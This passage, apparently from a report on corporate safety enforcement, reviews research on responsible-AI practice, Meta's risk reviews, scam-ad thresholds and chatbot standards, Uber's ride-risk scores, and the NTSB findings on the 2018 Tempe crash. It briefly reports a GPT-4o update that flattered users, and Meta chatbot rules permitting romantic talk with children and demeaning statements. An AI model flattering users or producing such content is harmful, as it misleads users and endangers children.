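The largest body of evidence on technology workers comes from research into "responsible AI", a term that covers fairness, transparency and privacy as well as safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI products. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys, and only two used controlled experiments. The research therefore describes in detail the problems practitioners see, but provides weak evidence about which remedies work.

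More than 120 of the studies report that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and evaluations that had to fit product teams' timetables, which sometimes left time only for superficial bias checks. Many met resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch. One would expect these findings if companies find a rule hardest to accept just as it starts to matter, or if the people who see a risk do not control the release date.

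More than 100 studies report that guidance and tools were too abstract to use in practice. Better wording alone would not be enough, because more than 120 studies found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training to do the work well.

These are counts of papers, so they don't show that three quarters of AI firms neglect safety. Researchers often choose this subject because they want to understand obstacles, and a study can report an obstacle that only some of its interviewees face. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Most of the research concerned older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to companies that develop the most advanced generative models. Much of it also deals with fairness testing, and people can neglect fairness testing and override red lines for different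 reasons.

### Evidence of improvement

Practice has also become more formal. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, and others discovered biases by chance or after complaints from outside. Studies published since 2023 describe established testing procedures, and fairness testing has become a habit for some developers. Companies have also created specialist jobs. Earlier researchers had found that people documented how a model behaves only if they felt like it, but some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation.

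Checklists have changed in a similar way. Earlier research found that developers rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. Madaio and colleagues (2024) observed data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items to suit their projects and building them into the tools they already used. Akbar and colleagues (2024) found companies replacing voluntary guidelines with mandatory checklists and internal audits. Other recent studies describe firms that require AI tools to meet specific risk thresholds before deployment.

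Part of the apparent improvement may come from whom researchers interviewed. An AI ethics specialist will probably describe a more formal process than a developer who has never met such a specialist, and specialists are easier to find now that companies employ more of them. Vaast (2025) partly avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

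The growth of formal procedures is therefore probably real, and it does not contradict the finding about priorities. A company can hire its first responsible AI specialists, write a mandatory checklist and still give most of its staff and time to the next release. Deng and colleagues note that review boards for AI systems remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority or resources. A threshold changes a launch only if the company holds back a product that fails it, and few interview studies are designed to establish whether this happens.

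### How guidance gets lost in daily work

People may leave it to someone else to apply a rule even when they agree with it. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who used generative AI at work or built it into products. Product managers coordinate the engineers, designers and other staff who develop a product, and usually set its daily priorities. Earlier research had found that engineers and ethics specialists saw them as the people who decide ethical questions, but the product managers in this study thought those decisions belonged to specialist teams or more senior managers. One said of the bureaucracy before a release, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

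In the invented firm, an engineer might notice that the text filter cannot read voice messages and mention it to the product manager. The manager assumes the safety reviewer knows, and the reviewer assumes the manager would have told her about any serious problem. The voice messages go out unfiltered, though nobody has decided to break a rule. Harrington's older study of computer misuse, which McNamara and colleagues cite, found something similar in individuals. Codes of conduct had little effect on misuse, while people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger one.

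Incentives make it easier to leave the problem with someone else. Another product manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". This manager wanted a promotion and could not get one without releasing the product. A safety team that stops the release without explaining how to fix it gives such a manager good reason not to ask for a review.

Staff may also conclude that guidance does not apply to them. In some of the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners believed that their work raised no ethical issues. More often, they could not work out what a general rule required. Bughin (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that their organisations struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies. This was largely because the guidelines did not correspond to specific stages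 of development. A data scientist cannot tell from an instruction to "ensure fairness" whether to act while collecting data, training the model or testing it.

Box-ticking is harder to detect because the records look complete. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair. An auditor who checked only whether the team had tested for fairness would have passed them. Deng and colleagues describe a related problem, a classic case of decoupling, in finance, human resources and healthcare, where organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided anyone with the skills to do it.

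Adding procedures can lead to more box-ticking. Deng and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that practitioners feared their processes were turning into bureaucratic exercises. One of the three is Vaast's study, in which practitioners described growing attention to ethics.

People seem more likely to keep following guidance when it is part of a task they have to do anyway. A product manager in Smith and colleagues' study described a tool for requesting data. The manager enters the licence terms and how the data was collected, and once the request is approved, the request's number goes into the product's record, where security, compliance and accounting staff can look it up later. Nobody has to remember a separate ethics review, and a missing number is easy to notice. The design is promising, but one person's description of one company's tool doesn't prove that the tool prevents harm.

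### Leadership commitment

Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people who worked in product management through the online research platform Prolific. About half were product managers, and the others included marketers, designers and engineers. The researchers asked respondents which of eight responsible AI practices they had adopted, what made responsible use of generative AI difficult, and whether their workplace had leadership commitment, ethical principles, a policy on generative AI or clear incentives.

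The most common practice, which 47% reported, was protecting data privacy. Thirty per cent had tested for bias and 25% had audited a generative AI tool. Only 14% had carried out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and 20% had done none of the eight practices. The most common difficulty, which 77% reported, was a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like.

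People who reported leadership commitment were more likely to report each of the eight practices. After adjusting for firm size and industry, Smith and colleagues give figures between 1.94 and 4.42, which they describe as the number of "times" by which commitment increases the likelihood of a practice. The figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread in this way.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30% of people without committed leaders test for bias, their odds are 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43. With an odds ratio of 4.42, the odds for people with committed leaders would be about 1.89, or a share of 65%. They would be a little over twice as likely to test for bias, not 4.42 times as likely. The table shows what the lowest and highest ratios would mean for three invented starting points.

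| Share who follow the practice without leadership commitment | Share with commitment, odds ratio 1.94 | Share with commitment, odds ratio 4.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 30% | 45% | 65% |
| 50% | 66% | 82% |

These would still be substantial differences. But the gap between an odds ratio and a simple ratio grows with the size of the effect, so the study's most striking figure is affected most. According to its abstract, organisational conditions make some practices up to fourteen times more likely. That figure is an odds ratio of 14.44 between having a policy on generative AI and carrying out adversarial testing. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that 43% of people with a policy did, which is less than nine times the share. The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 43 respondents reported adversarial testing.

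The association does not show that committed leaders cause people to adopt the practices. A company with a large legal department may have both leaders who talk about responsibility and staff who run audits, because the lawyers demand both. Employees who carry out audits may instead persuade their leaders to take the subject seriously. The answers may also reflect the respondents more than their firms. Someone who has just completed an audit has probably heard more about the company's commitments than a colleague who has not, and someone who likes to appear responsible may answer yes to both questions.

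The interviews make a causal effect more plausible. Several product managers said that a clear message from the top lets staff raise worries and justifies the time they spend on them. One stressed that managers also have to measure employees on this work, since otherwise everyone will focus on growth and speed. The survey only partly fits this account, because clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices, including audits and adversarial testing, but not significantly with protecting privacy or documenting data and models. Smith and colleagues suggest that people can do these two on their own, with little time or money.

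The eight practices did not include refusing or delaying a launch. A respondent could have worked for committed leaders, taken the training, run an audit and still seen the company release the product unchanged. The survey therefore offers some evidence that leadership affects how much safety work people do, but none on whether it gets written limits enforced.

### The limits of self-report

Almost all the evidence about technology workers is self-reported. Workers may exaggerate their own good conduct, as the Ontario hospitals may have done when they reported full compliance. They may also exaggerate their employer's failings, particularly if they agreed to an interview out of frustration, and the two errors do not necessarily cancel out.

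When McNamara and colleagues ran pilot interviews, participants had trouble remembering ethical decisions at work and seemed uncomfortable discussing their own. The researchers therefore switched to hypothetical situations, but these let them measure only what people intended to do. In a hypothetical situation, a developer can say she would refuse to write cheating software without facing pressure from a manager.

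Recruitment can also bias the results. A large California technology company distributed the call for Smith and colleagues' interviews to its employees and partners, and some participants then recommended others. The researchers acknowledge that this method may have attracted people already interested in responsible AI. They promised that the company would not see the data. Google funded the study. The interviewees probably do not represent product managers in general, though their accounts may still be accurate.

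Self-report is still the best evidence for some questions. A release log can show that a team skipped a review, but not that its members thought another department had already done it. Researchers would need to combine interviews with records or product tests to find out whether guidance changes products.

A large firm could also run the missing experiment by giving 100 product teams the same written rules and randomly assigning half of them to use software that blocks a launch until the required safety features are present. Testers who did not know which teams had the block would then check the finished products. If the teams with the block released far fewer products with missing features, the difference would be due to enforcement, because every team had the same rules. The firm would also need to count the exceptions each group requested, because a block that executives routinely lift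 would change the products little.

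## Internal documents disclosed by reporters and courts

Internal documents avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys and interviews, because employees wrote them for colleagues, often while a decision was still open. They can preserve the wording of a rule, the warnings staff gave and sometimes the names of those who approved it. Reporters have obtained documents about a review trigger, a risk threshold and a red line at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Lawsuits have brought out documents from the ride-hailing company Uber about safety features that it tested or studied but did not make compulsory.

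### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, human reviewers had to approve changes to Meta's apps before they were released to billions of users. The reviewers checked whether a change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. Meta's 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the privacy reviews.

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, citing internal documents obtained by the American broadcaster NPR. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff in a March 2025 post that the company was "empowering product teams".

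Under the new process, a team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, it immediately receives a decision from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements and launches. The team can choose to have a person review the project if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

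The review trigger therefore still applies, but launches that used to wait for a reviewer now go ahead unless the team asks for one or the questionnaire results require one.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The documents show that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts can be true, because some decisions in sensitive areas are low-risk, such as changing the colour of a teenager's settings page. Whether the arrangement is safe depends on who classifies decisions as low-risk and what information they use.

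Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller defence in an interview with the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision but said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". The company had looked for parts of its past decisions that it could "write down ahead of time" and have software apply. He gave the example of rules for deleting data, which people write and software applies to a new product before a final human review. Anything the software flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person.

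Automation may well improve enforcement of a rule like the one on deletion, because software applies it the same way every time, while a busy reviewer may forget it. But the software depends on the team's answers to a questionnaire. The team behind the hypothetical chat for teenagers did not count voice messages as a new feature, so it would answer "no" when asked about new ways for adults to contact minors, and the software would flag nothing. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He added that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy.

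An audit is likely to catch such mistakes only if it is large or well targeted. Suppose Meta automated 900 reviews and the software missed a serious risk in 9 of them. An audit of 45 reviews chosen at random would have about a 63% chance of finding none of the 9. An audit that concentrated on products used by minors would do better if the missed risks were mostly in those products.

### Meta's threshold for banning fraudulent advertisers

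Meta's standards forbid advertisements for scams, but the company bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. Likely fraudsters below that level can keep advertising but must bid more to win the auctions in which Meta sells its advertising space. Meta calls these higher prices "penalty bids". Reuters reported the 95% threshold in November 2025, in an investigation that Gulf Times reprinted as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. The investigation drew on papers that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions wrote between 2021 and 2025.

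A threshold this high permits much of what the policy forbids. If the software accurately estimates that 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 900 of them are fraudsters, but Meta would ban none of them.

The choice of 95% also implies a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. Among advertisers rated at exactly 95%, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest business. Refusing to ban anyone below that level makes sense only if one wrongful ban does about as much damage as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. That may be reasonable if a ban would ruin a small shop and the frauds are petty, but not if each fraudster takes people's savings. The comparison is less stark because Meta could also use penalty bids instead of banning an advertiser or doing nothing. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said tests after Meta introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly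 lower advertising revenue.

Other rules were lenient even with advertisers Meta had caught. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, and some "High Value Accounts" stayed open with more than 500 strikes. In many cases, the wording of the policy didn't cover the scam. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke the rules. The rest, according to an internal presentation, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so a lower threshold would not have helped with them.

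The most disputed figure concerns how much revenue enforcement could cost Meta. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135m out of $90bn. Unlike an ordinary risk threshold, which requires a firm to act, this limit would have required the team to stop acting once it was reached, however many scams remained. Revenue lost from honest advertisers blocked by mistake counted towards the same limit. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

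Meta's targets give Stone's answer some support. After a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in October 2024, executives set a target to cut the share of revenue from fraud, unlawful gambling and banned products from about 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% in 2025. On half-yearly revenue of $90bn, that cut would be about $2.5bn, almost 19 times the supposed limit. The limit may have been flexible, as Stone said. Or Meta may have expected to lose much less than $2.5bn, because when it removes a scam ad from an auction, another advertiser buys the space.

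There is better evidence that revenue influenced enforcement in general. Fortune (2025), citing the Reuters documents, reports that when enforcement staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta sought assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact". In one document, Meta anticipated fines of up to $1bn. According to another, it earned $3.5bn every six months from the scam advertisements with higher legal risk, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. On Kydland and Prescott's reasoning, a firm in these conditions has little incentive to keep its own rule. The same document recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, but Stone denied that this was company policy.

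Stone called the documents "a selective view" and said the 10.1% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The drop could mean there were fewer scams, but users also had some reason to stop reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports of fraudsters who had messaged them.

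### Meta's content standards for chatbots

Enforcing a rule doesn't prevent a harm that the rule permits. In August 2025 Reuters described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document that set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. The report, which appears in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, says the document ran to more than 200 pages. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

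The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness. They drew a red line at describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A tester applying the standards would have had to pass a romantic conversation with a 12-year-old unless the chatbot described the child that way.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Stone said that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualised role play between adults and minors, and that the company had removed them. The removal followed questions from Reuters, although a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey dates it to after Reuters had made the rules public. In both accounts, Reuters prompted the change. Stone also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its prohibition inconsistently. The company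 declined to provide the updated standards.

If Stone is right, Meta had a general policy that forbade these conversations and a detailed manual that allowed them. People who train a chatbot have to judge specific replies, so they are likely to rely on the manual's worked examples. The limit would then have been lost when someone turned the policy into instructions, which is a different failure from ignoring, reinterpreting or rewriting it. Everyone who followed the instructions would have thought they were complying.

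The approvals are harder to interpret, because sign-off by staff from several departments does not show that each of them read every example. A lawyer may have checked the sections on legal advice and assumed that a child safety specialist had checked the rest, much as product managers interviewed by Smith and colleagues trusted that someone else had approved a release. The approvers may instead have read the passages and accepted them. Earlier drafts with reviewers' comments could distinguish between these explanations.

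The standards also show how an exception can undermine a rule. They prohibited hate speech but allowed the chatbot to write statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, including a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The standards stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Because the standards set the outer limit of what the chatbot could do, an overly permissive example mattered more than it would have in a guide to good practice.

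### Uber's ride-risk scores and optional safety features

*Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on sealed court records, internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. In 2016, data scientists at Uber reported that safety incidents on its rides were rare but predictable. The company then built a tool called Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, or S-RAD, which scores possible pairings of drivers and passengers so that Uber can choose a safer match. In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, the tool "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on Uber's basic service. An internal presentation described it as potentially the most effective intervention against such assaults.

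By 2022 Uber was using S-RAD across the United States, but according to a 2024 document, it "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied that the tool can reduce incidents overall but cannot reliably predict whether a particular trip will lead to one. She said that blocking every late-night request from a bar would leave people stranded and encourage them to drive drunk or walk home unsafely.

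A trial in Phoenix in early 2026 revealed more about the scores. Jaylynn Dean said an Uber driver had raped her in November 2023, when she was 19. Uber maintained she had consented. According to Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*, S-RAD had scored her pairing with the driver at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the late-night average for the Phoenix area. Uber's threshold for blocking a trip varies by city and time of day. The company did not tell Dean the score, and Sunny Wong, its director of applied science, said telling riders would not be practical.

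Wong also said that reading the score as a probability would be misleading, and Uber's published figures support him. *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable* (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026) reports that Uber counted 2,717 sexual assaults in 2021 and 2022, or 0.0001% of trips. That is one in a million, so even a trip 50 times as dangerous as the average would have a risk of 1 in 20,000. The count covers only the categories that Uber chose to publish. Steel found that Uber had received reports of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 trips between 2017 and 2022 but had disclosed 12,522 serious assaults. Nilles said that about 75% of the 400,181 were less serious, such as flirting or explicit language, and that some may have been false.

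One of Dean's lawyers suggested that Uber could prevent half of all reported sexual assaults by blocking the 10% of trips with the highest scores, though this figure was not a test result. If it were correct, and the rate were one assault per million trips, Uber would block 200,000 trips for each assault it prevented. With a broader definition of assault, it would block far fewer trips per assault prevented. A passenger whose trip is blocked loses little if another driver arrives five minutes later, and Nilles's objection applies only if nobody comes.

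Wong testified that the score ignores past complaints against the driver. Steel's *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road* cites a 2017 internal report that found incidents were 12 times more likely when a driver had previous reports of sexual misconduct. An early version of the risk model included a driver's safety history. Uber does use complaints elsewhere, adding "notations" to a driver's record depending on the severity of the report and the evidence, and it bars the driver after three notations.

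Soon after he became chief executive in 2017, Dara Khosrowshahi proposed inexpensive cameras that would record every trip by default. Employees judged the plan feasible and cost-effective, but Uber decided not to require cameras. According to internal communications, the decision was made largely because requiring equipment might lead courts to treat drivers as employees, who cost much more than contractors. Nilles said that practical difficulties and privacy mattered at least as much.

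Uber also found that matching women drivers with women passengers made rides much safer. It introduced the option in Saudi Arabia in 2019 but did not launch it in the United States then, partly because it estimated that discrimination claims and other lawsuits could cost more than $100m. Leaders approved an American pilot in 2024, then postponed it days after the presidential election because it was "not the right environment to launch". In July 2025 the company announced tests in three cities. Nilles said Uber had needed time to consider the cultural and legal issues and build a reliable service.

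These reasons have some merit, since cameras intrude on passengers' privacy and a discrimination claim might succeed. But the drawbacks Uber recorded would mostly affect the company, while leaving the features out would harm passengers and drivers. The most quoted line in the papers comes from a 2021 brainstorming document on global safety standards, which described the aim as "to protect the company and set the tolerable risk level for our operations". Because the document was for brainstorming, it is weak evidence of what Uber adopted. Nilles responded that no level of sexual assault is tolerable.

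Uber's service for teenagers shows that the company could set a stricter minimum standard. Drivers on the teen service must have no reports of sexual misconduct. On the ordinary service, employees do not usually investigate complaints that Uber classes as less serious, such as leering or flirting, and the driver receives an automated warning.

Even a clear decision to remove a driver could go unenforced. In June 2024 Uber's monitoring system flagged a driver in Texas for removal, but he kept working and, a month later, sexually assaulted a 12-year-old passenger. A jury convicted him. Nilles said that complaints about an extra person in his car had prompted the flag. Uber never sent him a final warning, although Nilles said the company aims to do so in such cases.

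### What the verdicts against Uber decided

Juries have reached different conclusions about Uber's responsibility. Carrier Management (2026) reports that a California state jury found in September 2025 that Uber had been negligent in its safety measures, but that the negligence was not a substantial factor in the passenger's harm. In February 2026 the federal jury in Phoenix found that the driver was Uber's "apparent agent", because Dean could reasonably assume that he worked for the company, and awarded her $8.5m.

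The Phoenix jury made Uber pay damages for its driver's assault but rejected the claims that the company had been negligent or had designed a defective product. Dean's side had argued that compulsory cameras and stricter background checks would have prevented the assault. A juror quoted in Courthouse News' *Uber liable for sexual assault by driver* said the driver had shown no obvious red flags when Uber took him on. In March Uber asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that Arizona law did not allow it to be held liable for what the driver did, according to Law360's *Dean v. Uber Technologies Incorporated et al*.

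The Phoenix case was the first of several bellwethers, test trials that help both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. Reuters' *Uber faces second driver sexual assault trial following $8.5 million verdict* (2026) reported more than 3,300 similar claims. In the second trial, a jury in Charlotte, North Carolina, held Uber liable for a driver grabbing a passenger's inner thigh and awarded her $5,000 (McAvoy, 2026, *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver's creepy behavior*). Uber settled the third case just before opening statements (Varona, 2026, *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*).

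The legal distinction between products and services also limited what juries could consider. In a ruling described by Top Class Actions (2025), the judge dismissed product liability claims about matching passengers and drivers by risk because they concerned Uber's service, not a product. He allowed claims about the lack of an option to choose a driver of the same gender, a feature he compared to parental controls in other apps.

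### How leaks and lawsuits select the evidence

A dated internal paper can be strong evidence of what a company knew. The 2017 report on previous complaints, for example, makes it implausible that Uber was unaware of the pattern. Internal papers can also establish the exact wording of a rule, which is valuable when a company publishes only a summary. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that documents like the chatbot standards are among the best available descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave. He said he would like AI companies to be more open about them, though he found it understandable that Meta had kept this one confidential.

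Such papers are much less useful for learning how often a company keeps to its limits. Employees have little reason to contact a reporter about a launch that the safety team stopped without dispute, and passengers who get home safely do not sue. The table compares two invented firms that each make 1,000 launch decisions. It assumes that papers about a breach have a 20% chance of becoming public, and papers about any other decision a 0.2% chance.

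| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that broke a written limit | 50 | 500 |
| Breaches that become public | 10 | 100 |
| Other decisions that become public | 2 | 1 |
| Breaches as a share of public cases | 83% | 99% |

If one firm kept to its written limits 95% of the time and another only half the time, the public would still see mostly failures from both. Counting public breaches would show which firm did better only if breaches at both were equally likely to be disclosed. A firm facing thousands of lawsuits will probably have more of its documents made public than a firm with the same record and no lawsuits.

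Lawsuits can produce a fuller record than leaks, because a court can order a company to hand over papers it would rather withhold. But plaintiffs' lawyers ask mainly for evidence of failure and show the jury the most damaging parts. Companies are selective too. Uber picked the Charlotte case for trial, according to The New York Times' *Second Jury Finds Uber Responsible for Sexual Assault by a Driver* (2026). When a case settles before trial, as the third one did, no jury hears the evidence. Attorney-client privilege keeps other papers out of the record. *'Lessons Learned'* (Atkins, 2026) describes an appeal hearing on Uber's attempt to take back 42 documents it had handed over by mistake, where one judge seemed reluctant to allow it.

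Meta's complaint that reporters had a selective view of its advertising papers is plausible. The same papers include targets for reducing scams and managers' congratulations to staff who had succeeded. But Meta holds the rest of the record, and outsiders cannot correct the selection without it. Figures that a company chooses to release have the opposite bias. Uber says it has removed more than 185,000 drivers for misconduct. This is evidence that it often enforces its rules, but readers cannot calculate the rate of enforcement without knowing how many drivers it should have removed.

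Complete operating records would be more useful than leaked memos or company totals. For S-RAD, a researcher would need the score of every proposed trip, the blocking threshold at that time and place, whether Uber dispatched the trip, and any later report of assault. With these, the researcher could calculate how often Uber applied its threshold and what a stricter one would have prevented. The court has asked Uber about the preservation of S-RAD, and in May 2026 the parties filed an agreement to give the company more time to answer (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Stipulation re Extension of Time to File Response re S-RAD Preservation*, 2026).

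## Case histories: automated driving, software security, service reliability and a chatbot update

Documents that were leaked or disclosed in lawsuits mostly show a limit at the moment it failed. Official investigators and some companies have published fuller accounts that let readers trace a rule from its wording to its result. The four cases are Uber's self-driving car unit, Microsoft's security rules, Google's reliability targets and an update to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Uber and OpenAI accounts exist because something went wrong. Google's main document is a model policy, so it shows how the company thinks a limit should work, not how its teams behave.

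| Case | What the firm had written | Who could stop a release or test | What a stop cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars, 2018 | A phone ban and a drug-testing policy, but no safety plan | The operator at the wheel; no dedicated safety manager | Fewer cars on the road, or a second wage in each | Supervisors rarely checked the rules, and a pedestrian died |
| Microsoft's software, from 2002 | Security comes before new features | A security adviser, subject to appeal to executives | A month's work by 7,000 programmers at the start, then later releases | Review became routine, but a federal board criticised the company's security culture in 2024 |
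| Google's online services | Releases halt when failures exceed a set budget | Reliability engineers, with disputes going to the chief technology officer | New features wait, possibly for a month | Little public evidence on how often teams comply |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | The model should not flatter users, but no launch test for this | Those who approved the launch; testers could only advise | A delay to one update | OpenAI launched the update and withdrew it within days |

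### Uber's automated driving unit

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee at the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, had a television show streaming on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated and found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. The agency also listed two other contributing factors, the pedestrian's decision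 to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

Uber had a clear red line on phone use by its test drivers. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* quotes Uber's policy that "no driver shall use a hand-held mobile device while driving a test vehicle". Posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban. Each car had a camera that filmed the driver, so Uber could check compliance at little extra cost.

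Supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary scheme prescribed dismissal for any physical use of a phone while operating a test car. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. She spent nearly a third of the fatal trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. If she had behaved like this on earlier shifts, a supervisor who watched a few minutes of video would probably have noticed.

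Uber also did not enforce its drug-testing policy. The policy called for tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident, but Uber never tested this operator, even though her supervisor came to the scene of the crash. The agency found that drugs and fatigue had not affected her driving, but it cited the missing tests as evidence of how Uber treated its own rules.

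Other dangers had no rule. The unit employed more than 1,000 people and had a technical team for system safety, but it had no safety plan for its operations and no manager responsible solely for the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, both ran the tests and had to judge whether they were safe. In place of a plan, staff had Uber's corporate "norms", and nobody could have used norms such as "We do the right thing. Period." or "We make bold bets." to stop a test.

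Without a plan, nobody had to assess the combined effect of separate decisions that each removed a layer of protection. Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency brakes whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Uber's software also waited one second before any hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to act. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake fully just to reduce the impact.

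In Tempe, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, and it could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second wait used up most of that time.

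Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency brakes would have avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British testing institute recreated the crash with a dummy and also found that the brakes either prevented the collision or greatly reduced the speed. Uber could have addressed this danger by requiring every test car to have emergency braking at least as good as the original manufacturer's, which would have exposed the problem before the car left the garage.

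The most revealing decision was Uber's move from two people in each car to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and another recorded the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet that made recording easier, so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Uber's driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague sat beside her to notice if she picked up her phone.

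Nothing forced Uber to notice the loss. Its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at spotting a system's failures as those failures become rarer. Many uneventful trips could therefore reassure managers while making operators less attentive. This fits Rasmussen's account of how layered defences erode unnoticed.

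Deliberate risk-taking explains the Uber case less well. Uber chose to use one operator for efficiency, and the agency faulted it for not adequately recognising the danger of complacency, not for knowingly accepting it. Investigators knew the outcome, which can make a danger look more obvious than it was. But they had video, vehicle data and company records, so they did not have to rely on memory.

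Stopping tests after the crash set Uber back far more than stopping before it would have. Uber suspended road tests in all its locations the next day, closed the Tempe operation in May and did not return to public roads until 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash. It then limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

By then Uber had put two people back in each car. It had also set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and any employee could ask for testing to be suspended over a safety concern. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, so enforcing the phone ban no longer depended on someone choosing to check. Uber also left Volvo's automatic braking on, after changing the frequency of its own radars and working out with Volvo which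 system should take priority. The conflict between the two systems was a real technical obstacle, but Uber could have resolved it earlier.

Uber's drug-testing rule barely changed, yet its records now showed full compliance. This is good evidence that the earlier problem was enforcement, not wording. It doesn't show which change made the difference, because Uber changed its staff, structure and supervision together during a federal investigation. The company expected to take until 2024 to complete a full safety management system, with regular risk assessment and checks that its controls worked. In December 2020, it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company.

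### Microsoft's security rules

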